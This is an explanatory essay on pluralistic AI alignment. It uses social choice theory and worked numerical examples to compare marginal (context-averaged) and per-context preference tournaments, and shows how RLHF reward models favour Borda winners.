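# Averaging human preferences over contexts: marginal and per-context tournaments in pluralistic AI alignment

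## Comparisons, contexts and the two kinds of tournament

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend and want. Pluralistic alignment is the part of that work concerned with how one system can serve people who want different things. Much of its data comes from people who see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choice often depends on the context, such as who is asking, why and where. A developer who gathers many such choices can hold a separate contest among the responses in each context, or average the results over all contexts and hold a single contest on the averages. The two methods can produce different winners, and the usual way of training language models is much closer to averaging.

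The tools for studying the difference come from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Its work on tournaments, where every option is compared with every other, fits pairwise choices especially well.

### Training on pairwise choices

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it using human judgments, because people can recognise a good response far more easily than they can write rules for one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a numerical score. The usual fitting method assumes the Bradley-Terry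 model, in which the chance that one response wins is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a response a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The developer then trains the language model, called the "policy", to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities.

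The score depends on the prompt and the response, and on nothing else about the person asking. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. That has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where they really disagree, fitting the scores settles the disagreement, whether or not anybody meant it to. (Under idealised conditions the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores, the average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.)

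### Observed and hidden context

A context is anything that may change which response people prefer, such as the prompt, the user, the user's purpose, the culture or the criterion of judgment. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that the better answer may depend on the user's education if the question is technical, on whether the user is a doctor if it is medical, and on where the user lives if it is about etiquette. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it should hold in every conceivable circumstance and non-basic otherwise. They think many of the choices annotators make, perhaps most, are non-basic.

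It is hard to say how much of the disagreement among annotators comes from context. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators as low as about 65%, where chance agreement would be 50%. Annotators who imagine different users will disagree, but careless clicks and pairs of nearly equal quality also lower agreement. The same researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 judgments in which every preference flips under some alternative context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay with nutritional facts and history is better under one criterion, while the essay that considers the economics of the food industry is better under another. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, generate these reversals, so the dataset shows how easily they can be constructed but is little evidence of how often real users produce them.

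Context is observed if the system has access to it and hidden otherwise. The prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) are all observed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as information that affects annotators' choices but does not reach the reward model. They count many things as hidden context, including the annotator's identity, since developers pool everyone's choices anonymously. The criterion can also be hidden. In one part of a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data does not receive the criterion behind each choice. A person's random wavering also fits their definition, as a passing state of mind that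 nobody recorded.

A user can easily turn hidden context into observed context by stating it. Adding "it's for my five-year-old" to a question, for example, reveals the user's purpose without changing the person or the question. Pitis and colleagues build this into their notation, where a prompt is a partial statement of what the user intends and extra context makes a longer prompt.

### What pluralistic alignment asks for

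*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that training on human feedback fits a model to an "average" preference and so treats variation between people as noise, when it carries information. The paper describes three forms pluralism could take in a model. Suppose somebody asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, such as the case for a ban, the case against it, and the case for a partial ban. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Somebody still has to decide which answers qualify, and if they decide badly, the model presents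 weak positions as equal to strong ones.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a shopkeeper, a culture or a school of political thought. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, including reward models that adapt to a particular user or group.

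A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60% of the population favours a ban, the model favours it in 60% of its replies. This suits a researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated respondents. It is less obviously suitable for a general chatbot, because it is unclear which population the chatbot should match, and because the chatbot would express common but harmful opinions as often as that population does.

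Steerable pluralism is the closest of these to keeping contexts apart, and it depends on observing the context. A single response that wins on average is neither steerable nor distributional. It could still be Overton pluralistic if it lays out several views, and Sorensen and colleagues allow that ordinary RLHF may push models toward such answers to the extent that users like them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model specifically to present several perspectives.

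### Winners and cycles

The win probability P_ab is the chance that a person prefers response a to response b in one comparison. If ties are excluded, P_ab + P_ba = 1. Halpern and colleagues define this chance by drawing an annotator at random, so P_ab = 0.7 means that 70% of annotators would pick a. The same value could also come from identical annotators who each pick a 70% of the time.

For each pair of responses, a tournament records which one wins with probability above 1/2. It does not record the margin, so a win at 0.51 counts the same as a win at 0.99. If the probability is exactly 1/2, neither response beats the other; the definitions below assume that this never happens.

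A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head to head. There can be only one, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper, calls it natural to require that a model output the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

Often no ranking fits all the results. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, for example, the results form a cycle. Condorcet already knew that majority voting can produce cycles even when every voter has a consistent ranking. In the handbook chapter *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein prove a stronger result, due to McGarvey, that for any pattern of wins and losses, some group of voters with consistent rankings will produce it by majority vote. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the probability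 that no Condorcet winner exists approaches one as the number of responses grows, for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards. That result assumes that annotators' preferences are random. Real annotators share a good deal of taste, so the result is a reason for caution about large candidate sets but does not give an estimate of how often cycles occur in practice.

When there is no Condorcet winner, one can return a set of responses or a lottery over them, such as the maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average. Two sets matter most here.

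The top cycle contains every response that can reach every other through a chain of wins. If a beats b and b beats d, then a reaches d, even if d beats a directly. Equivalently, the top cycle is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. It is also called the Smith set or GETCHA.

The uncovered set is more selective. A response covers a rival if it beats the rival and everything that the rival beats. The uncovered set contains the responses that nothing covers, which are exactly those that can reach every other response in at most two wins. If b beats a but does not cover it, then a beats some response c that b does not beat. So c beats b, and a reaches b through c. Since a path of one or two wins is a chain, the uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle.

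Brandt and colleagues give an example with four options in which the two sets differ. Option a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a.

| Response | Beats | Wins needed to reach its most distant rival | In the top cycle | In the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2 (d, through b) | yes | yes |
| b | c, d | 2 (a, through d) | yes | yes |
| c | d | 3 (b, through d and a) | yes | no, b covers it |
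| d | a | 2 (b or c, through a) | yes | yes |

The top cycle rules out nothing here, which is a common complaint about it. It can even contain a response y when everyone prefers some other response x. The uncovered set excludes y if each person's preferences are transitive, because anyone who prefers y to a third response z then also prefers x to z. So x beats every response that y beats, and therefore covers y. When a Condorcet winner exists, both sets contain only that response.

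Neither set is an Overton window, because a response can lose every contest and still be reasonable, in the sense that a sizeable minority agrees with it.

### Averaging before the contest or after

Now suppose the win probabilities can differ between contexts, and let P_ab(c) be the win probability of a against b in context c. The per-context tournament for c records which of these probabilities are above 1/2. Each context has its own tournament, and the results in one do not affect the results in another.

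For the marginal tournament, give each context a weight q_c, its share of the whole, with the weights summing to one. Average first:

P_ab = Σ_c q_c P_ab(c)

The marginal tournament takes the weighted average of each win probability P_ab(c) over the contexts c and records which averages lie above 1/2. These averages are still win probabilities, because P_ab(c) + P_ba(c) = 1 in every context, so the averages for a pair also sum to 1. The term "marginal" comes from probability theory, where marginalising over a variable means averaging it out.

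Consider two correct answers to the question "why is the sky blue?" The technical answer explains that air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength. The simple answer explains that sunlight is a mix of colours and that the air bounces the blue part around the most. Suppose half of the people who ask are physics students revising for an exam, and half are parents looking for something to tell a small child.

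| Context | Weight | Chance that the technical answer wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics student | 0.5 | 0.90 | technical |
| Parent of a small child | 0.5 | 0.20 | simple |
| Average over both | 1 | 0.55 | technical |

The technical answer wins the per-context tournament for students, and the simple answer wins the one for parents. With equal weights on the two groups, the technical answer also wins the marginal tournament, because its average is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. If students make up 40% of the weight, the average falls to 0.48 and the simple answer wins. The marginal winner changes when the students' share is 3/7, or about 43%. The weights don't affect the per-context results.

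A reward model whose input doesn't include who is asking can learn only the average preference. In a thousand comparisons split evenly between students and parents, the technical answer wins about 550, the same count that a thousand people who all mildly preferred it would produce. The Bradley-Terry scores for the pair then differ by about 0.2. Later training can amplify this small gap. If the policy starts out giving both answers equally often, a β of 10 raises the technical answer to about 88% of replies for both groups, and a β of 20 raises it to about 98%.

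How finely to divide the contexts is also a choice. The 0.90 for physics students is already an average over those who want the formula and the few who don't. In the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, once every hidden detail is fixed, a comparison either has a certain outcome or is an exact tie, and all other win probabilities come from averaging over details. A per-context tournament for students is therefore a marginal tournament over kinds of student. If a single context includes everybody, the per-context and marginal tournaments are the same.

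### From AI agents to human preferences

The phrase "marginal tournament" comes from *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026), an April 2026 preprint on evaluating AI agents when their results against each other form cycles. The method starts with a model that predicts the probability that agent a defeats agent b in context x, such as a type of task or a specific prompt. The model gives each agent a score in each context, and a Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a win probability. The method then averages these probabilities over an evaluation distribution Q, which represents the setting in which people will use the agents. Alqithami calls the resulting table the marginal probabilistic tournament and uses it to compute approximate versions of the top cycle and the uncovered set. Within any one context, the scores rank the agents and so rule out cycles, which means that any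 cycle in the table comes from the averaging. The preprint also proposes context-specific tournaments for data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, with separate results for coding, creative writing and reasoning.

The competitors in those tournaments are AI agents, but the definitions need only a table of win probabilities, so they can be extended to individual responses, with human preference deciding each match. Both parts of this extension have precedents. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues averaged human choices between responses over hidden context, without using the language of tournaments. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines a Condorcet winner among a language model's responses by counting how many individuals prefer each one to each rival.

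Two agents can compete on any prompt, so it makes sense to average their results across coding tasks and poems, but two responses can compete only if they answer the same prompt. The average for responses therefore runs over whatever the prompt leaves unknown, and the weights should reflect the people who send that prompt. Pitis and colleagues write these weights as a distribution over intentions given the prompt. The question "Why is the sky blue?" would have one set of weights on a physics forum and another in a homework app for primary schools.

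The list of competitors also becomes open-ended, because a language model can write an effectively unlimited number of responses, whereas an evaluator can name all the agents under test. Any tournament therefore covers only the responses that somebody has generated, and a Condorcet winner among four responses may lose to a fifth that was never included.

The largest change is in where the weights come from. Alqithami treats Q as a crucial setting that the evaluator chooses, and warns that different choices can produce different winners. In a set of human comparisons, nobody may have chosen the weights, which can result from who the annotators were and whom they had in mind. If 80% of the annotators in the sky example judged as physics students would, the technical answer would average 0.76, even if most of the people who later asked the question were parents.

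## How averaging over contexts changes which response wins

If we take the context weights as fixed and leave aside who should set them, the per-context win probabilities determine the marginal tournament. Averaging can create a cycle even when no context contains one, and it can produce a winner that wins in no context. It cannot reverse a head-to-head result that all the contexts agree on, but some rules for choosing an overall winner can still go against a unanimous choice.

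### A cycle from orderly contexts

Suppose we compare three responses to the same prompt, a, b and c, in three equally weighted contexts. Each context has a different ranking, and the higher-ranked response in any pair wins 90% of the time.

| Context | Ranking | a beats b | b beats c | c beats a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | b, c, a | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | c, a, b | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
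| Average | none | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

Each context has an obvious winner and no cycle. The marginal tournament has no winner, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.633. The top cycle and the uncovered set both contain all three responses, so neither narrows the choice.

The example produces a cycle whenever the higher-ranked response wins with a probability p above 1/2, not only at 90%, because each average is (1 + p)/3, which then exceeds 1/2. At p = 1 the averages reach 2/3, and the example becomes Condorcet's original paradox with contexts in place of voters. No mixture of strict rankings can produce a stronger cycle of three. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three steps, so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2, and the weakest is at most 2/3.

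A flat 90% is a little artificial, since people usually prefer the first response to the third more reliably than to the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if neighbours in the ranking win 90% of the time, the first response beats the third 98.8% of the time, and the averages around the cycle fall to 0.604. With milder preferences, where neighbours win 60% of the time, the cycle nearly vanishes. The averages are then 0.503, and distinguishing that from a tie would take roughly 150,000 comparisons per pair. So this kind of cycle is a concern mainly when preferences within each context are strong.

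Cycles matter in practice because a reward model gives each response a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that scores can reproduce every head-to-head result if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. In the example above, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores. Training on those scores does not change the responses' relative frequencies, even though each context has a clear favourite.

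With unequal weights, this cycle lasts as long as no context has more than half of the total. Once a context passes one half, its ranking becomes the marginal ranking. That simple rule depends on preferences being equally strong everywhere. When they aren't, two contexts are enough for a cycle, even if their rankings are exact opposites:

| Context | Weight | a beats b | b beats c | c beats a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
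| Ranks a, b, c firmly | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Ranks c, b, a mildly | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.845 |
| Average | 1 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.549 |

Both contexts follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the firm context, a response beats the one ranked just below it almost every time, so a two-place gap barely raises the win probability. In the mild context, a two-place gap raises it from 0.70 to 0.845. The firm context therefore decides the two contests between adjacent responses despite its smaller weight, and the mild context decides the contest between a and c. Ordinary majority voting could not produce this cycle from two blocs of voters, because the larger bloc would win every contest.

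### A winner that wins in no context

Suppose writers ask an AI system for feedback on a short story. Half are about to submit the story to a magazine, and half are beginners who have just finished their first. Response a is a blunt critique, response b is warm encouragement, and response m is encouragement followed by the main criticisms. Among the writers about to submit, a beats m with probability 0.55, and m beats b with probability 0.90. Among beginners, the probabilities are the same but with a and b swapped. In each group, the Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a beats b.

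| Pair | Writers about to submit | Beginners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| m against a | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| m against b | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| a against b | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.500 |

The critique wins in the first context and the encouragement wins in the second. On average, m beats both with probability 0.675, so it is the marginal Condorcet winner without being the winner anywhere. It loses narrowly to each context's favourite and wins heavily against the other response. The contest between a and b ends in an exact tie, although each context has a decisive result. (Alqithami notes that averages can tie in this way. The tie doesn't affect m's victory.)

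Response m wins across a wide range of weights, whenever the writers about to submit make up between 1/9 and 8/9 of the total. Outside that range, the favourite of the larger group wins.

A response can win the marginal tournament even if it ranks next to last in every context. Suppose response m faces five rivals in five equally weighted contexts. In each context, m beats one rival with probability 0.95 and loses to each of the other four with probability 0.55. The rival it usually beats is different in each context. Response m therefore ranks fifth of six in each context, but its average probability of beating each rival is (4 × 0.45 + 0.95)/5 = 0.55, so it wins the marginal tournament. Whether m is a good compromise is a separate question.

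### Where the weights tip a result

When two contexts disagree about which of two responses wins, there is a tipping point, as in the sky example: a weight at which the winner under the average changes. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7 in the first context and 0.2 in the second. If the first context has weight w, the average is 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.5w, which crosses 1/2 at w = 0.6. In general, the tipping point is (1/2 − p₂)/(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the win probabilities in the two contexts. It is above 1/2 in this example because a loses the second context by a wider margin than it wins the first.

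Near a tipping point, small errors in the weights can change which response wins. Alqithami proves that if the per-context probabilities are right, no average can be wrong by more than half the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. If that limit is smaller than the narrowest margin in the marginal tournament, the errors can't change any result. For example, suppose a developer gives the first of two contexts a weight of 0.65 when the correct weight is 0.58. The limit is then 0.07. The developer's average is 0.525, so a seems to win, but the correct average is 0.49 and b wins. The actual error of 0.035 is half the limit, because the limit allows for win probabilities that differ by 1 between contexts, and here they differ by 0.5.

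Uncertainty about the weights is easier to handle when the same response wins under several candidate sets of weights. Each average changes linearly with the weights, so a response that is the marginal Condorcet winner under two sets of weights also wins under any mixture of the two. In the short-story example, a developer who thinks that writers about to submit make up between 20% and 80% of users needs to check only those two values.

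All of this assumes that every pair of responses gets the same context weights, but discarding ties can make the weights differ between pairs.

### Averaging first or counting contexts first

Another way to combine contexts is to count how many each response wins. Suppose a beats b with probabilities 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 in three equally weighted contexts. Response a wins two contexts to one, but its average probability of beating b is 0.373, so b wins the marginal tournament.

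Counting contexts is equivalent to rounding each win probability to 0 or 1 before averaging. The two narrow wins become full wins, and the heavy defeat counts no more than a narrow one would. Averaging the probabilities directly keeps the margins, which can give a small context a lot of influence. If a wins with probability 0.51 in every context except one where it never wins, and that context has 2% of the weight, then a's average win probability is 0.98 × 0.51, which is just below 1/2, and the result is reversed.

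Two-tier elections have the same problem. A candidate can win most of the districts and lose the overall vote, much as George W. Bush in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016 won the US presidency with fewer votes than their main opponents. Social choice theorists call this the referendum paradox or the compound majority paradox. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) treats the simplest case, with two candidates, equally sized districts, and every possible vote count in a district equally likely. With three large districts, the paradox occurs with probability 1/8.

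The paper's figures for larger odd numbers of districts, which rise steeply to 0.270 for nine, appear to be wrong. Direct integration under the same assumption gives 0.143 for five districts, 0.150 for seven and 0.154 for nine, with a limit of 1/6. This limit agrees with an earlier conjecture of about 0.165, which the paper describes as unlikely.

The figure of 1/8 carries over to responses if a pair's win probabilities are spread evenly and independently around 1/2 across three equal contexts. Probabilities spread between 0.4 and 0.6 give the same 1/8 as probabilities spread between 0 and 1, because the result depends on the size of the margins relative to each other. The two methods will disagree less often if one response is clearly better overall, with win probabilities centred on 0.7, for example.

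Counting the contexts each response wins can still produce cycles. In the example with three contexts, each response still beats the next one by two contexts to one. The cycle from two opposite rankings disappears, because the heavier context now decides every pair. The mixed feedback is also no longer the winner, since it wins one context and loses one against each rival.

### What survives averaging

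Suppose a beats b in every context c that has positive weight. Then P_ab(c) > 1/2 in each of them, and since the weights sum to one,

P_ab = Σ_c q_c P_ab(c) > Σ_c q_c × 1/2 = 1/2.

If a beats b in every context, it also beats b on average, so a response that is the Condorcet winner in every context is also the marginal Condorcet winner. Likewise, a response that loses to every rival in every context comes last in the marginal tournament, and a ranking that all the contexts share is also the marginal ranking. Every reversal so far has therefore required contexts that disagree about at least one pair.

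The guarantee covers head-to-head results, but a system may have to choose a response when there is no Condorcet winner. Minimax is one rule for doing so. It looks at each response's worst defeat and chooses the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A response can win by minimax in both of two contexts and still lose on average:

| | a beats b | b beats c | c beats a | Worst defeat of a | Worst defeat of b | Worst defeat of c | Minimax winner |
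|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | a |
| Context 2 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | none | 0.68 | 0.51 | a |
| Equal average | 0.605 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.605 | 0.51 | c |

Context 1 contains a cycle, which can happen because a context is usually itself an average over unrecorded details. Response a wins there because its worst defeat is the smallest of the three. It also wins in context 2, where it narrowly beats both rivals. Response b beats c by a wide margin in context 1 but loses to it by a wide margin in context 2, so averaging nearly cancels the two results and reduces c's worst defeat to 0.51. Response a's defeat by c shrinks only to 0.52, so c wins after averaging.

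### Reinforcement

Minimax lacks the property here that social choice theorists call reinforcement, an axiom due to H. P. Young. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) states that, under this axiom, if two separate electorates have any winners in common, exactly those common winners should win when the electorates merge. The axiom applies here if we treat each context as an electorate whose relative size is the context's weight.

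Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that reinforcement conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one. The cycle from the start of this section gives a short proof for rules that treat all responses alike. Let context 1 be that cycle, with 0.633 at each step. Nothing distinguishes the three responses there, so the rule must return all of them as tied winners. In context 2, let a beat c with probability 0.51 and b with probability 0.81, and let c beat b with probability 0.80. Response a is the Condorcet winner of context 2, so a is the only winner the contexts have in common, and reinforcement requires a to win the equal average. But on average c beats a with probability (0.633 + 0.49)/2 = 0.562, and c beats b with probability (0.367 + 0.80)/2 = 0.583. The marginal Condorcet winner is c, so the rule has to break one requirement or the other. (Maximal lotteries return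 probabilities over responses instead of a set of winners, and this argument doesn't apply to them.)

Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement but does not always select the Condorcet winner. A response's Borda score in the marginal tournament is the weighted average of its Borda scores in the contexts, so a response with the highest score in every context also has the highest score on average. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) proves reinforcement for scoring rules in general. In the example just given, a's average Borda score is 0.58 and c's is 0.57, so a wins by Borda although c beats it head to head. Under idealised conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, so standard RLHF would at least favour a response that is the Borda winner in every context, provided that the rivals are the same in each.

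Kemeny's rule gives little protection to a system that has to give one answer. It returns a whole ranking, chosen to maximize the sum over all pairs of the higher-ranked response's win probability. The same 2015 paper cites a theorem of Young and Levenglick that, among rules that return rankings, only Kemeny's satisfies reinforcement, respects Condorcet winners and treats all options alike. But reinforcement for rankings applies only when two contexts share a complete ranking. In the minimax example, Kemeny's rule ranks the responses a, b, c in context 1 and a, c, b in context 2, but c, a, b on average, so a drops to second even though it ranks first in both contexts.

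Reinforcement also fails in real elections. Under instant-runoff voting, officials count first choices, eliminate the candidate with the fewest, and repeat. In Alaska's special House election of 2022, this eliminated Nick Begich first, although he would have beaten either of his rivals head to head. Mary Peltola won, but *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) finds hundreds of ways to divide the state's districts into two groups so that Begich wins an instant runoff in each. A developer who compares responses through rounds of elimination could get the same kind of result.

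How much this matters is debatable. *Split Cycle* (2020) argues that reinforcement is not compelling for every kind of vote. When a rule uses the full combined record, there is no obvious reason for its choice to match what it would have chosen from each part alone. This seems right in the minimax example, where response a won context 1 only because its defeat was the mildest in a cycle, and adding the second context changed which defeat was mildest. Reinforcement is harder to dismiss when each context has a response that beats all the others, but in that case the marginal tournament already respects any agreement between the contexts.

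### How often cycles occur

We know from theory that averaging can produce cycles, but finding out how often it does so with human preferences requires data. The evidence is indirect, and each study defines a voter differently.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the voters are three people who each score three responses to the same prompt. The first person gives the responses 2, 1 and 3 points, the second gives 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, but a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3, the highest value possible for such a cycle. The example is constructed, so it isn't evidence of how often such cycles occur.

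The same paper uses those nine numbers to build a cycle among three language models, even though everyone agrees on the quality of every response. Each model produces one of three responses at random. The first model's responses are worth 2, 4 or 9, the second's 1, 6 or 8, and the third's 3, 5 or 7. The first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. These probabilities average over the responses each model might give, so a cycle among models doesn't prove that people want different things.

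*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* does estimate how often cycles occur, but in simulated and theoretical populations. Each annotator is a voter who ranks the responses strictly. For three responses, the researchers randomly drew the share of the population holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as n grows, but the theorem gives no values for the constants, so it doesn't show how large n must be. With three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n, more slowly than the probability of having no cycle.

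Those theorems assume that annotators draw their rankings independently from one distribution. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a fixed weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. Across the whole population, this model gives Bradley-Terry win probabilities, which never form a cycle. The cycles in those theorems therefore come from asking a small panel, and for any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, a large enough panel would remove them. A cycle that comes from averaging over real differences between contexts would remain no matter how many people the developer asked.

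Records of actual votes look more orderly. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers more kinds of data, including sports results and city rankings, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of all cases but only 37% of the city rankings. Ties explain much of the shortfall. In another 8% of all cases and 28% of the city rankings, an option loses to no rival but ties with at least one. Alqithami finds a single-member uncovered set, which in a tournament without ties means a Condorcet winner, in 33 of 36 sets of human rankings.

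These figures can miss cycles among options that all lose to the winner, but those cycles don't matter to a system that needs only the best response. A bigger limitation is that elections usually have a handful of candidates, while such a system may have to choose among hundreds of nearly equal responses.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compare language models using test results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They treat metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, so one model beats another if it ranks higher on more metrics. They find cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

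That figure comes from a search in which the researchers tried, for each subject, every combination of three models with all 20 combinations of three metrics out of six. With about 22 models, this gives up to 30,000 chances to find a cycle, and a single cycle was enough for the subject to count. Their other results, shown in the table, give a better idea of how common cycles are. The table compares how often three metrics produced a consistent overall ranking with the rate for random rankings.

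| Models compared | Consistent ranking, MMLU | Consistent ranking, random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

When the metrics were accuracy, time and length, one model beat every other in 3,965 of 4,731 cases, or 84%. Real metrics therefore produce an overall winner far more often than random ones do, but a winner still becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows. These results don't measure human preferences, and the models are old, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each metric also counts as one vote regardless of its margin, so the method is closer to counting contexts than to averaging win probabilities.

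Gordienko and colleagues attribute part of this order to single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Rankings of responses that differ mainly in length or technical detail might well be single-peaked. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. But this theorem assumes voters with strict rankings and doesn't extend to contexts with win probabilities. The two opposite rankings in the earlier example, a, b, c and c, b, a, are single-peaked along the line from a to c, and their average still has a cycle.

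Researchers can also use cycles to infer the contexts that may have caused them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to make repeated pairwise choices. In nearly all cases, the resulting inconsistencies were too large for a single ranking with random noise to explain. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings often predicted the choices better. The voters here are components of a fitted statistical model, and no outside evidence confirms that they are real. They also don't always reflect values. For one language model, Denver ranked third among US cities by population in some components and 41st in the largest component, which looks like confusion about a fact.

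Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. A component with 59% of the weight favours children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours doctors and executives at their expense, and a third has the remaining 15%. If preferences were equally strong in all three, the largest component would decide every pair because it has more than half the weight. The marginal tournament would then contain no cycle, and it would not show that about a quarter of the weight is on a nearly opposite ranking.

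## What an averaged win probability measures

An averaged win probability of 0.55 means that response a beats response b in the marginal tournament. We can't infer from it which response standard training will favour, or which one would do people the most good, and those can be different responses.

### Three targets

Suppose people ask which painkiller to take for a headache. Response a names one in one line. Response b is a short paragraph comparing a few. Response c is a full page that also warns people who take blood thinners. The users fall into three groups, and the last three columns give the benefit of each response in arbitrary units.

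| Users | Share | Ranking | Benefit of a | Benefit of b | Benefit of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a quick answer | 55% | a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Want some detail | 40% | b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Take blood thinners | 5% | c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 30 |

If everyone picks the response they rank higher, then P_ab = 0.55, P_ac = 0.55 and P_bc = 0.95. Each response comes first on a different measure:

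| Response | Head-to-head wins | Borda score | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| b | 1 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| c | 0 | 0.25 | 1.90 |

Response a is the marginal Condorcet winner. Response b has the highest Borda score because it beats c by such a wide margin. Response c loses both of its contests but has the highest average benefit if the people on blood thinners gain more than 20 units from it.

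Standard training favors b. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores b at 1.33, a at 0.89 and c at 0. Those scores imply that a beats b 39% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. If the policy initially gives the three responses equally often, training with a β of 10 raises b's share to about 99% of replies.

### Why trained scores follow Borda

This example illustrates a general result about an idealised reward model. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons among a fixed set of responses to one prompt, draws both responses in each pair at random from a distribution D, and lets the model give each response any score. The fitted scores then rank the responses exactly by Borda score, with rivals drawn from D and a response counted as tying with itself.

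The proof is short. Fitting looks for the scores r that make the observed choices most likely. At the best fit, no small change to the score of a response y can improve matters, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. With σ for the logistic function, that condition works out as

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) P_yz.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. The fit therefore matches every response's average win rate, even where it mispredicts a particular pair, as it did with a and b. Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)), which always increases with t and is the same for every response. Since the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

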